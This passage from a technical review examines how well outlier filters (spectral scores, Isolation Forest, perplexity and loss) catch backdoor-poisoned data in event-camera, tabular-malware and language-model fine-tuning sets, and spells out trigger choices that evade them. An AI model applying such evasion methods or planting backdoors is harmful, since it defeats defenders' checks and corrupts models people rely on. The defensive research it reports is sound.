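At a 1% false positive rate, the spectral score caught every burst recording in the convolutional networks for N-MNIST and DVS-Gesture. With front-loading, it caught 100% in the N-MNIST network and 83% in the DVS-Gesture network. It was unreliable in the other four combinations of dataset and network, where a follow-up check gave AUROCs between 0.26 and 0.83. Activation clustering caught no burst recordings.

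The follow-up check ruled out data augmentation as the cause of the separation. Only the clean recordings had been randomly augmented before filtering, so the score might have been detecting the augmentation. In the two successful networks, augmentation alone gave an AUROC of about 0.5, and the separation stayed at 1.00 when both groups were augmented.

The DVS-Gesture success is also surprising because half of the target class was poisoned, a share at which the spectral score had collapsed on CIFAR-10 in Tamang's experiments. With 48 poisoned and 49 clean recordings, the class mean lies almost exactly halfway between the two groups' averages. If all the poisoned recordings were on one side of the mean, each could outscore every clean one only if nearly all the distances from the mean were equal to within about 2%. More likely, the poisoned recordings lay on both sides of the mean with the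 clean ones between them. That would happen if the direction of greatest variation reflected differences among the poisoned recordings themselves. The score can therefore still work when half the class is poisoned, but a defender cannot know in advance whether it will.

### Five statistics of the time profile

Riaño and colleagues also built a filter that needs no network. For each recording, it computes the share p_b of all events that fall in bin b. The 16 shares form a time profile, which the filter describes with five statistics:

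1. Entropy, −Σ p_b log p_b, divided by log 16 so that a flat profile gives 1, and then reversed so that a concentrated profile scores high.
2. The peak, which is the largest of the 16 shares.
3. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all bins hold the same number of events and close to 1 when one bin holds them all.
4. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_b log(p_b / q_b), which measures how far the profile is from the average clean profile q.
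5. The phase lag. The filter rotates the average profile through all 16 positions and records how far it has to turn to match the recording best.

The threshold for each statistic is its 99th percentile among 2,000 clean training recordings. DVS-Gesture has only 1,176 training recordings, so the clean sample must have been smaller there. A recording's overall score is the amount by which its most extreme statistic exceeds its threshold. Up to 5% of clean recordings can exceed at least one of five thresholds, so holding the false positive rate at 1% generally requires a stricter cut-off on the overall score.

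At that rate, the filter caught 100% of the burst and front-loaded recordings on every dataset, and 93% to 94% of the shifted ones. These figures cover six combinations of dataset and network, but the filter does not use the network, so they amount to three separate tests per trigger.

The thresholds come from clean data, so the number of recordings the attacker altered affects the filter's precision but not the share of altered recordings it catches. On N-MNIST, 59 burst recordings were enough for 100% attack success. A filter that caught all 59 and flagged 1% of the clean recordings in the whole dataset would flag about 600 clean ones, so only 9% of the flagged recordings would be poisoned.

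### Which statistics register position

Reordering the time bins does not change the entropy, the peak or the Gini coefficient. Entropy is a sum over the bins, the peak is a maximum, and the Gini coefficient starts by sorting the shares. All three therefore measure how concentrated the events are, but not when the concentration occurs.

The divergence is different, as splitting the logarithm shows:

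Σ p_b log(p_b / q_b) = Σ p_b log p_b − Σ p_b log q_b

The first term on the right is the negative entropy, which does not depend on the order of the bins. The second term pairs each share with the average share of the same bin, so it can depend on position. But if the average profile is flat, log q_b is the same in every bin, so the second term is constant and the divergence does not depend on position either.

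To illustrate the difference, suppose the average clean recording has 10% of its events in each of the first eight bins and 2.5% in each of the last eight. The last column repeats the calculation for an average recording whose events are spread evenly across all the bins.

| Recording | Reversed entropy | Peak | Gini | Divergence, uneven average | Divergence, flat average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
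| Typical clean recording | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.19 |
| The same, shifted by eight bins | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Spread evenly over the first four bins | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| Burst in a busy bin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 2.30 | 2.77 |
| Burst in a quiet bin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 3.69 | 2.77 |

For a burst, the divergence is −log q_b, so it is largest where clean recordings have few events. Similarly, the white patch on a black border stood out because white was rare there. A shift changes only the divergence, and only if the average is uneven, so Riaño and colleagues added the phase lag. But the phase lag also requires an uneven average, because every rotation of a flat profile matches equally well.

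Averages over real recordings can be uneven because of how the data were made. In *Converting Static Image Datasets to Spiking Neuromorphic Datasets Using Saccades*, Orchard, Jayawant and colleagues (2015) recorded N-MNIST by turning the camera three times for 100 milliseconds each. The event rate peaks in the middle of each turn, when the camera moves fastest. It also depends on the digit. A "1" produces many more events during the third turn, which is horizontal, so some clean recordings differ from the overall average just because of their class.

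### Placements that nobody tested

Riaño and colleagues varied the trigger's placement when they measured attack success but not when they measured detection. This probably matters little for the burst, because a recording squeezed into one bin has a peak of 1 wherever that bin is, while a normal recording spread over 16 bins has a far lower peak. The burst position that cut attack success from 82% to 18% should therefore leave detection unchanged. Front-loading over more than four bins would be harder to detect, but it also weakened the attack.

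For the shift, the tested placement was the easiest to detect. Profiles wrap around, so eight of 16 bins is the largest possible shift. On N-MNIST, it also moves the three peaks into the gaps between them, because half of a 300-millisecond recording is one and a half camera movements. A shift of five bins would move each peak roughly onto the next one, and the divergence might barely rise. *Time Is All It Takes* (2026) points out that event cameras have natural timing noise and readout delays, so very small shifts could be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Missing these shifts does little harm as long as they work as poorly as they did here, but they might work better in an attack that changes labels.

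The filter also depends on how the developer divides the recording into bins. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (Adorante, Spieler and Levina, 2026) uses bins of equal duration for DVS-Gesture but bins with equal numbers of events for CIFAR10-DVS. With equal numbers of events, every profile is flat, so the five statistics cannot distinguish poisoned recordings from clean ones. The burst and front-loading would not work either if the attacker applied them to the original timestamps. Both keep the events in order, so each bin would receive the same events as before and the trigger would never reach the network.

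An attacker who rearranges whole bins afterwards avoids that problem. One trigger that Miah and colleagues tested swaps fixed pairs of bins. All three of their measures of change in event counts between the original and altered recordings were exactly zero. Under their definitions, swapping two bins with different counts would change two of those measures, so either the swapped bins held equal numbers of events or the calculation ignored their order. Equal numbers seem likely, because a delay that drops the last bin and repeats the first changed the total count on N-MNIST by only 0.09%, or about four events per recording.

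Even with bins of equal duration, a swap can be hard to detect. It leaves entropy, peak and Gini coefficient unchanged, and swapping bins i and j raises the divergence by

(p_i − p_j) log(q_i / q_j)

This is zero if the two bins hold equal shares. In the invented example, swapping a busy bin with a quiet one adds only 0.10, and swapping two busy bins adds nothing. With changed labels, swapping one pair gave 98.7% attack success when 5% of CIFAR10-DVS was poisoned and 52.2% when 1% was. Miah and colleagues did not test swaps with correct labels, nor did they test swaps against the filter of Riaño and colleagues. Riaño and colleagues warn that their results do not cover an attacker who preserves the statistics the filter uses.

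To catch a swap, a filter would have to examine the bins' contents, for example whether the motion continues smoothly from one bin to the next, or how a network responds to them. Miah and colleagues found that adding the trigger changed about two-thirds of the spikes inside the network on both CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101, a set of object recordings in 101 classes. Measuring that change requires the clean original, which a defender does not have, and Miah and colleagues leave building a detector to future work.

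Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, search the finished model for a class whose membrane potential can rise abnormally far above the others, without needing the original. When Miah and colleagues tried this method, it worked mainly on CIFAR10-DVS and detected none of the attacks on N-Caltech101. Like Neural Cleanse, it identifies a suspicious class, and the defender must still find the altered recordings within it.

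## Software files and tables: triggers made of column values

Placing a trigger in a table means only choosing its columns, because columns have no order like that of events in time. Moving events to another moment changes the order in which a network receives them. How unusual a poisoned row looks depends heavily on the value the attacker writes in the chosen columns.

### A rare value and a common one

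Suppose a table describes program files, and one column counts the sections in each file. Clean files have 6 sections on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The attacker writes the same number into this column in 1% of all rows.

| Value written | Mean of all rows | Standard deviation of all rows | Z-score of the poisoned rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26, which no clean file has | 6.20 | 2.81 | 7.0 |
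| 7, which many clean files have | 6.01 | 1.99 | 0.5 |

A threshold of 3 catches every poisoned row in the first case and none in the second, although the column and the poisoning rate are the same. Masking has a small effect in the first case, where the score would be 10 if the mean and standard deviation came from clean files only.

A z-score measures a value's distance from the mean, so a rare value can still have a low z-score. If half of the clean files had 2 sections and half had 10, a trigger value of 6 would appear only in poisoned files, but its z-score would be 0.

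### How Isolation Forest scores a row

Isolation Forest is a common outlier filter for tables. It measures how easily random cuts separate a row from the others. Each tree in the forest is built as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of rows.
2. Pick a column at random, and a cut-off at random between that column's lowest and highest values in the sample.
3. Divide the rows at the cut-off.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 within each part until every row is alone, the remaining rows are identical, or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

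A row's path length is the number of cuts on the way to its final group. Unusual rows tend to have short paths. As Szalai and Horváth (2026) explain in *RIFT*, the score compares the average path length h over all trees with a typical value c for a sample of n rows:

score = 2^(−h / c), where c = 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n

Scikit-learn's widely used Python version defaults to 100 trees and 256 rows per tree (*sklearn.ensemble.IsolationForest*). For 256 rows, c is about 10.2. A row that takes an average of 10.2 cuts to isolate scores 0.5, and one that takes an average of four scores 0.76.

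*Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the expected path length when there is a single column. For example, five files might have 4, 5, 6, 7 and 26 sections. The first cut falls between 4 and 26, and with probability 19/22 it falls between 7 and 26 and immediately isolates the file with 26 sections. That file has an expected path length of 1.14 and a score of 0.73, while the file with 6 sections has an expected path length of 3.45 and a score of 0.39.

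Zheng and colleagues also show that the method is less sensitive to outliers in the middle of a column's range. One cut can isolate a value at the edge, but a value in the middle needs at least two, one on each side. Groups of outliers are harder to detect than single ones. To detect a group at the edge, the gap between it and the clean values has to grow with the square of the group's size. Sampling reduces this problem because a sample of 256 rows from a dataset that is 1% poisoned contains only two or three poisoned rows on average, however large the dataset is.

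The contamination setting is the share of outliers the defender expects, and scikit-learn sets the threshold so that the forest flags that share of the training rows. For example, a contamination of 0.02 flags about 2% of the rows. If the defender leaves the setting on automatic, the threshold is a score of 0.5, and the number of flagged rows depends on the data.

### Malware classifiers and the columns a filter examines

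In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), Severi, Meyer and colleagues tested Isolation Forest against a clean-label attack. The attacker writes the trigger into harmless programs so that the classifier later accepts malware with the same trigger. The trigger covered 17 columns and was in 6,000 files, 1% of the whole dataset.

When the attacker chose each column's value separately, the filter removed all 6,000 poisoned files, along with between 11,184 and 15,362 of about 300,000 clean harmless ones. After retraining, the classifiers recognised more than 99% of the malware with the trigger. When the attacker chose values that occur together in real harmless files, the filter did no better than deleting files at random. For one classifier, it removed 204 poisoned files (3.4%) and 3.0% of the clean harmless files. For the other, it removed 175 poisoned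 files (2.9%) and 4.4% of the clean harmless files.

That less visible trigger was also weaker. Even before filtering, the two classifiers still recognised 83% and 85% of the malware that carried it.

The filter's success against the first kind of trigger depended on which columns it examined. Severi and colleagues ran it on the 32 columns that mattered most to the classifier, assuming the attacker would use important columns. When run on all columns, it caught only about 1% of the poisoned files.

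The random choice of columns can explain this. If all 17 trigger columns are among the 32, a path of eight cuts almost certainly uses at least one of them, but with about 2,400 columns the chance is below 6%. The small image patch had a similar problem when a filter averaged the scores of all pixels. Placement therefore matters for this filter in at least one way, since it cannot detect a trigger in columns the defender left out.

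### The same columns with different values

Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, kept the trigger columns fixed and varied only their values. They used two versions of EMBER, a dataset that describes Windows programs in more than 2,000 columns. The trigger covered 17 columns in the 2018 version and 19 in the 2024 version. The poisoning rate was 1%, apparently of the whole dataset, and the contamination setting was 0.02. The forest again used 32 important columns.

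The next table gives averages over three runs in which the attacker poisoned harmless files that resemble malware. Attack success, measured without any filtering, is the share of malware that the clean model detects but the backdoored model classifies as harmless once the trigger is present.

| Values in the trigger columns | Attack success, 2018 | Recall, 2018 | Attack success, 2024 | Recall, 2024 |
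|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Frequent values with little influence on the classifier | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Values that favour the label "harmless" | 88.7% | 98.6% | 93.4% | 99.0% |
| The same, within a set frequency range | 95.4% | 90.3% | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| 95th percentile of each column | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
| Values with little influence that occur together | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
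| Values that favour "harmless" and occur together | 86.9% | 0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| Values from typical harmless files | 42.7% | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |

At the extremes, more effective triggers were easier to detect. The forest caught every row with rare values, which made very effective triggers, and no rows with values from typical files, which made the weakest ones. Between these extremes, the relationship was weaker. On the 2018 data, the 95th-percentile trigger was both more effective and far harder to detect than the one with values that favour "harmless". On the 2024 data, one trigger succeeded almost as often as the rare values did, but the filter caught only a tenth of its rows.

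Some of these results vary widely between runs. The standard deviation is 19 percentage points for the 79.3% result and 18 for the 72.3% result.

The frequency of each value does not fully explain the recall. The method in the second row favours frequent values, but the forest caught nearly all of its poisoned rows. That method chooses each column's value separately, so the combination may not occur in any real file. But the 95th-percentile trigger is also set column by column, and most of its poisoned rows escaped. They may have escaped because columns such as file size contain a few enormous values. Most random cuts would then fall in the wide, nearly empty range above the 95th percentile, leaving the poisoned rows among the ordinary ones.

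Recall close to zero is worse than chance here, since flagging 2% of the rows at random would catch about 2% of the poison. Writing typical values into 17 columns can make a file look more ordinary. The filter still deletes 2% of the rows, almost all of them clean. Even with perfect recall, half of the flagged rows would be clean if both percentages refer to the same set of rows. Utomo and colleagues do not report how many clean rows the filter removed.

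They also repeated the experiment with harmless files chosen at random. On the 2024 data, no trigger succeeded more than 17.4% of the time, but the forest still caught every row with rare values, so a trigger can be easy to detect even when it rarely works. On the 2018 data, recall for the 95th-percentile trigger was 26.3% with random files and 6.3% with files that resemble malware, so detection also depends on the rest of the row.

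Two other filters gave broadly similar results. With the files that resemble malware, the spectral score caught 59% to 98% of the rows for the first two triggers in the table, and 1% to 10% for the 95th-percentile trigger and the trigger made of values that have little influence and occur together. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense clusters, caught 64% to 77% for the first two triggers and 27% to 44% for the other two.

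The spectral score had done much worse in the experiments by Severi and colleagues, where it removed 15% of the harmless files and at most 16% of the poisoned ones, again about what chance would give. The scale of the columns may be part of the reason. Utomo and colleagues first standardised every column. Without that step, the columns with the largest numbers mostly determine the direction of greatest variation. Isolation Forest avoids this problem because it places each cut between a column's own lowest and highest values.

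The trigger columns never changed, so these results show the effect of the values, not the effect of placement. The experiments altered only the numbers in the table, not the programs. An attacker may not be able to produce every value by modifying a real file, so the results may not fully apply to real files.

### Outside and inside the normal range

In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues made a similar comparison using the features of a trained network. One trigger set a single column to a value above its maximum by 10% of the column's range. The other set three columns to their most common values, a combination that no clean row had.

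Pleiter and colleagues computed spectral scores from 64 features of TabNet, a neural network for tables. Rows with the out-of-range trigger separated clearly from the clean rows. When the trigger used common values, the two groups overlapped on HIGGS, a dataset of simulated particle collisions, and separated less clearly on CovType, which records the type of forest on plots of land. They show these results as histograms and give no recall or false positive rate.

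They suggest that the overlap on HIGGS occurs because the common values already made a clean model predict the target class in most cases, so the backdoored network could learn the trigger without treating the poisoned rows very differently. A raw-column score can therefore miss a trigger because each value is ordinary, and the spectral score can miss the same trigger because the network did not need to learn a distinctive feature.

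The separation weakened when the attacker used the values most common within the target class. The poisoned rows in CovType were still distinguishable, but one of the clean classes had a similar distribution of scores, so a defender who didn't know the target class could easily have suspected the wrong one.

### Poisoned rows that look more ordinary than clean ones

*CatBack* tested Isolation Forest against an attack that changes many columns at once but keeps the altered rows close to each column's most common value. The poisoning rate was 2% of the whole dataset. Isolation Forest flagged 520 rows in a table of census records and 9,296 in CovType, but none of them were poisoned.

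In both cases, the number of flagged rows equals the number of poisoned rows, so the defender apparently knew the exact poisoning rate. Flagging the same numbers of rows at random would have caught about 10 poisoned rows in the census data and 186 in CovType. The poisoned rows must therefore have looked more ordinary than many clean rows. A higher contamination setting would first delete more of the unusual clean rows and might remove the poisoned rows only after discarding a lot of data.

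DBSCAN, which flags rows in sparsely populated regions, also did poorly. On the census data it flagged 18% of the poisoned rows and 56% of the clean ones. On CovType it flagged 23% of the poisoned rows and 14% of the clean ones, which is slightly better than chance, but only about 3% of the flagged rows were poisoned.

The spectral score mostly failed against this attack, but it found much of the poison in a small bank-marketing dataset. *CatBack* also reports that Neural Cleanse failed completely, but most of that result was inevitable because four of the five datasets have only two classes. As with the two types of radio signal, a MAD rule then gives both classes the same index, here 1/1.4826, or 0.6745, which is below the cut-off of 2. Eleven of the twelve indices for the backdoored models on these four datasets are between 0.66 and 0.68. The method could have flagged a class only on CovType,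 which has seven classes, and the highest index there was 1.5.

The same problem affects Beatrix, a defence that looks for unusual correlations between a network's features and compares the classes with a MAD rule. Its result for most of the models is −0.3938, the natural logarithm of 0.6745.

### Changing the columns

Two experiments varied the trigger columns, but both measured only attack success. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) studied pretrained models that read labelled example rows for each prediction. They put the trigger in the first, middle, last or randomly chosen columns of two network-traffic tables. The attack succeeded at least 91.7% of the time on one table and 96.7% on the other.

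Their fixed trigger value was 10 standard deviations above the mean, so it should stand out in any column if few rows carry it. If the mean and standard deviation include the poisoned rows, its z-score would be about 8.1 at their lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%. At their highest rate, 20%, masking would reduce the z-score to 1.95, below the usual threshold of 3.

Pleiter and colleagues found that the choice of column matters mainly when very little of the data is poisoned. With 3% of the data poisoned, almost every column gave close to 100% attack success. At lower rates, some columns needed at least twenty times as much poison as others. Columns with evenly spread values tended to work worse than those with values concentrated in a narrow band.

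The same difference would affect detection. Suppose the clean values in two columns both range from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.5, and the attacker writes 1.1 into one of the columns. If that column's clean values are evenly spread, their standard deviation is 0.29 and the trigger's z-score is 2.1. If most of them lie close to the mean and their standard deviation is 0.05, the z-score is 12. A z-score filter would find the trigger most easily in the kind of column where the attack tends to work best. A check against the range of trusted clean data would catch it in either column.

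## Text and fine-tuning data: perplexity as an outlier score

A row of a table already consists of numbers, but a filter for text has to compute some first. The usual choice is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A language model reads from left to right and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. For a text of m tokens, w₁ to w_m, the perplexity is

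exp(−(1/m) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

A token's surprisal is −log P, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. If the model gives every token in a ten-token sentence a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose an attacker inserts the letters "cf", and the model gives them a probability of 1 in 100,000. The perplexity rises to 43, even if the other probabilities stay the same. A trigger that does not belong in a sentence should make the sentence improbable, so a filter can look for poisoned examples by their high perplexity.

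### A z-score for incoming text

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with a baseline that uses a z-score of perplexity. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, computes the perplexity of each input. The mean and standard deviation come from a set of clean texts, and the rule flags any input with a z-score above 3. This baseline screens inputs to a finished model rather than training data, but a defender could score training texts in the same way.

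The baseline did badly. In one test, the inputs were questions about everyday social situations, and the trigger was a rare string such as "cf" at a random position. The rule flagged 99% of the triggered inputs but also 97% of the clean ones. In any set of values, at most 10% can lie three or more standard deviations above the mean, so the clean inputs cannot have resembled the clean texts used to calculate the mean and standard deviation. The false positive rate on these questions also ranged from 32% to 97% depending on the trigger, even though clean inputs contain no trigger. The test is therefore weak evidence about perplexity itself, but it shows that the rule can fail badly when the reference texts differ from the inputs.

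### Broken English among film reviews

An older experiment did apply perplexity to training data. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made a model classify negative sentences as positive if they contained a chosen phrase, such as the title of a James Bond film. The poisoned training examples did not contain that phrase. An algorithm created them from sentences that did, replacing words one at a time until none of the phrase remained and choosing replacements that preserved the effect on the model. When the phrase was the film title, the attack succeeded 49% of the time with 50 such examples.

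This procedure produces broken English, such as "the problem is that j youth delicious", so perplexity should help find the poisoned examples. Wallace and colleagues ranked all 6,970 training sentences by their perplexity under GPT-2. The 622 with the highest perplexity, about 9% of the data, included 18 of the 50 poisoned examples, averaged over three trigger phrases. A random sample of 622 sentences would have included four or five.

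Perplexity was therefore informative, but 604 of the 622 sentences were clean. Wallace and colleagues attribute this partly to the style of film critics, who write many complex and unusual sentences. A language model also assigns low probability to these.

### Poisoned text that is easier to predict

In an experiment from October 2026, high perplexity was the wrong sign of poisoned data to look for. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied data that developers might use for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Training on the data raises the model's score on a benchmark, which gives developers a reason to use them, but it also plants a backdoor.

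The experiment covered three tasks. In MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the trigger was changing the answer options' format from "A." to "(A)", and the attacker's answer was always the content of option A. In a collection of tweets, the trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence, and the attacker labeled every tweet about it as negative. In FalseReject, a set of harmless requests on sensitive topics, the triggers were self-harm prevention and safer drug use, and the attacker's answer was a refusal. The attacker poisoned 5% of the whole training set for MMLU, 10% for the tweets and 2% for FalseReject. When developers trained on the poisoned data and tested on an untouched benchmark, the attack succeeded 92% to 100% of the time.

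Wu and colleagues used GPT-2 to score equal numbers of clean and poisoned inputs and flagged those with the highest perplexity, keeping the false positive rate to at most 5%. The last two columns of the table are estimates of what other rules would catch at a 5% false positive rate.

| Data | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC | Recall, highest perplexities (measured) | Recall, lowest perplexities (estimate) | Recall, both ends (estimate) |
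|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.7 | 20.7 | 0.414 | 2.8% | 9% | 6% |
| Tweets | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0.098 | 0% | 57% | 45% |
| FalseReject | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0.084 | 0% | 62% | 50% |

These estimates are based on the assumption that the logarithm of perplexity is normally distributed, with the same standard deviation in clean and poisoned texts. The mean for poisoned texts is then −√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) standard deviations below the mean for clean texts, which comes to 0.3 for MMLU, 1.8 for the tweets and 1.9 for FalseReject. Under the same assumption, the high-perplexity rule would catch 2.6%, 0% and 0% of the poisoned texts, close to what Wu and colleagues measured.

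Deleting a random 5% of the texts would have removed more poison than the high-perplexity filter did. None of these triggers puts a strange word into a sentence, so there is little reason to expect high perplexity. For the tweets, the low perplexity may have nothing to do with the backdoor. The clean examples were real tweets, full of slang and abbreviations, while the texts about artificial intelligence came from a pool of generated ones. A low-perplexity filter might only be separating generated text from real tweets, and it would fail if the attacker used real tweets on the topic.

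*Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) found the same reversal in another attack. The poisoned inputs in that attack repeat an instruction from earlier in the text, which makes them easier to predict.

More elaborate text detectors can fail as well. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three on poisoned instruction-response pairs that read like ordinary material on their subject. Most configurations detected none of the poisoned pairs. The best reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.378.

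### Low loss after training

Wu and colleagues also scored the answers. They fine-tuned a model on the poisoned data for two epochs (passes through the data) and computed its loss on each example, which is the average surprisal of the training answer given the question. Such filters usually delete examples with high loss, on the theory that a wrong answer remains hard to predict. The AUROC was 0.029 for MMLU and 0.000 for the other two datasets.

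An AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. At 0.029, a random poisoned example has a lower loss than a random clean one about 97% of the time. Ranking examples from lowest loss to highest instead turns each AUROC into one minus its value, so one of these three scores becomes 0.971 and the other two round to 1.000. The loss separated poisoned and clean examples almost perfectly, but a filter that deletes the examples with the highest loss would remove mostly clean ones.

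The likely reason is that the attacker's rule is easy to learn. Predicting a clean MMLU answer requires knowledge of the subject, but predicting a poisoned one only requires detecting the parentheses and copying option A, and hundreds of examples teach this same rule.

This also suggests that the direction of the loss difference changes during training. Before fine-tuning, the model hasn't learned the attacker's wrong answer, so the loss on poisoned examples should be higher than on clean ones. If it ends up lower, the two must be about equal at some point in between, and the score is useless there. Wu and colleagues measured the loss only after fine-tuning and ran each configuration once, so the timing of this change is unknown.

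### Checking both ends

A defender who does not know whether poisoned examples have unusually high or unusually low perplexity could flag both, though this requires more than adding a second threshold. Wu and colleagues note that filtering in the opposite direction may help, but they did not test it.

First, a two-sided test has to split the permitted false positives between high and low perplexity. With a false positive rate of 5%, each end gets 2.5%, which is why the two-sided estimates in the table are lower than those for low perplexity alone.

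Second, a z-score of raw perplexity cannot detect low values. Perplexity is never below 1, and a few very high values inflate its standard deviation. Under the assumption used for the table, the lowest possible z-score for a tweet is about −1.1, so a cut-off of −3 would never flag anything. Taking the logarithm of perplexity first, or using percentiles of trusted clean texts, avoids this.

Third, catching about half of the poison may not be enough. The training set of tweets had 1,000 poisoned examples among 10,000. If a rule that flags low perplexity caught 57% of them, about 430 would remain. In a separate test with one of the two models, 100 poisoned examples were enough for at least 99% attack success. The loss is more promising because it separated poisoned from clean examples almost completely.

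Clean text can also have low perplexity, for example because it is repetitive. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) tested a low-perplexity filter on program files used to train a code-completion model. The attacks make the model suggest insecure code when a certain comment, such as a licence notice, appears in a file. The filter computed perplexity with the poisoned model and deleted the 2% of files with the lowest values. This removed 47% to 60% of the poison in nine of ten attacks and 19% in the other.

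But the attacker had made many slightly altered copies of each file. When Rubel and colleagues built one of the attacks with almost no near-duplicates, the same filter caught 1% of the poison, so it had probably detected the copies rather than the backdoor. The filter would also delete harmless files that appear many times in a dataset, such as licence texts and standard templates.

In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues also search for unusually predictable text, but in a finished model's replies. Their method raises an alarm when the model gives its preferred token a probability above 0.99 more than ten times in a row. On the social questions, it caught 99.4% of the backdoored replies on average, with a false positive rate of 1.7%. The attacker's reply in that test was a fixed line of code that appeared in 10% of the model's training data. A backdoor that only changes a one-word label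 could not set off this alarm.

### How a long text hides a short trigger

Even an improbable trigger may barely change the perplexity of a long text. Suppose a text has n ordinary tokens with an average surprisal of s, and the attacker adds k tokens with a surprisal of t each. If the other probabilities stay the same, the average surprisal rises by

k(t − s) / (n + k)

The next table uses invented figures. Each of the three trigger tokens has a surprisal of 12, or a probability of about 1 in 163,000. Ordinary tokens average 3, which gives clean text a perplexity of 20.1. Average surprisal has a standard deviation of 0.5 across clean texts, and one ordinary token in 1,000 is at least as improbable as a trigger token.

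| Ordinary tokens | Perplexity with trigger | Rise in average surprisal, in standard deviations | Highest surprisal of a trigger token | Clean texts with an equally improbable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65.0 | 2.3 | 12 | 2% |
| 200 | 22.9 | 0.27 | 12 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 20.4 | 0.03 | 12 | 86% |

Averaging the score over all tokens dilutes the trigger's signal, as averaging over pixels dilutes the signal of a small image patch. The highest single-token score avoids this dilution, but as texts get longer, a larger share of clean ones also contain a token that scores as high. The highest score therefore may not separate a long poisoned text from clean ones.

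Rubel and colleagues found both problems in program files, which are often hundreds or thousands of tokens long. Their attacks replace one or two words in each poisoned file with random words, so that the insecure code never appears in full. A clean model should assign these random words low probability. But when Rubel and colleagues ranked whole files by perplexity under such a model, deleting the 2% with the highest perplexity removed at most 3.2% of the poisoned files. Removing 80% of the poisoned files would have required deleting at least 48% of all files.

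They then looked for a single peak by dividing each token's perplexity (1 divided by its probability) by that of the token before it. The file's score was the largest ratio. They expected a random word inside a familiar comment to stand out, because the poisoned model had learned the rest of the comment well.

This score failed too. Catching 80% of the poison required deleting more than half of all files, and for most of the attacks the deleted files contained about the same share of poison as the whole dataset. Rubel and colleagues do not explain the failure, but ordinary code has many such peaks. The ratio is largest where an unpredictable token follows a predictable one, as can happen when a programmer writes a new variable name, a number or a piece of text after a predictable bracket or equals sign. A long file has thousands of places where this can happen.

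Scoring parts of a text is a compromise between using its average surprisal and using its maximum. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with texts in a database that a model consults when it answers questions, rather than with training data. Its filter splits each text in two, computes the average surprisal of each half, and flags the text if the larger value is too high or if the difference between the halves is unusual in either direction.

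On one set of questions, a filter based on whole-text perplexity missed 41% of the poisoned texts and flagged 70% of the clean ones. A filter that scored the text in windows missed 29% and flagged 20%. The method of Cheng and colleagues, which compares the perplexity of a text's two halves, missed 4% and flagged 3%. It also deletes texts that are suspiciously similar to the question, so the improvement does not come from comparing the halves alone. The method's thresholds for the difference between the halves are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a random sample, which together flag about 5% of clean texts, not the 2.5% that Cheng and colleagues give.

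This score depends on where the trigger is placed. In the 200-token example, a trigger in the first half raises that half's average surprisal, and therefore the difference between the halves, by 0.26. A trigger in the second half lowers the difference by 0.26, so the rule has to be two-sided. A trigger that straddles the middle raises both averages, and the changes largely cancel. The larger of the two averages still rises, but by less than if that half contained the whole trigger. Overlapping windows would avoid this problem, because at least one window would contain the whole trigger.

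### The start, the end or somewhere between

The trigger's position can matter a great deal to the attacker. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, added the phrase "tell me seriously" to 181 short film reviews, 5% of the positive class, and left their labels correct. They fine-tuned a small language model on the data and tested it with the trigger in the same kind of position. The table shows attack success on other short reviews and on full-length reviews from a different collection. The last two columns show results with the trigger moved to the nearest sentence boundary.

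| Position of the trigger | Short reviews | Full-length reviews | Short reviews, sentence boundary | Full-length reviews, sentence boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99.2% | 72.9% | – | – |
| Start | 93.2% | 67.1% | – | – |
| After the tenth word | 84.9% | 40.6% | 98.9% | 32.0% |
| Random | 63.8% | 16.8% | 97.4% | 23.1% |

The end was the best position here but the worst in *BadGraph*. On short reviews, most of the disadvantage of a random position disappeared when the trigger no longer interrupted a sentence. The disadvantage remained on full-length reviews, so interruption does not fully explain it.

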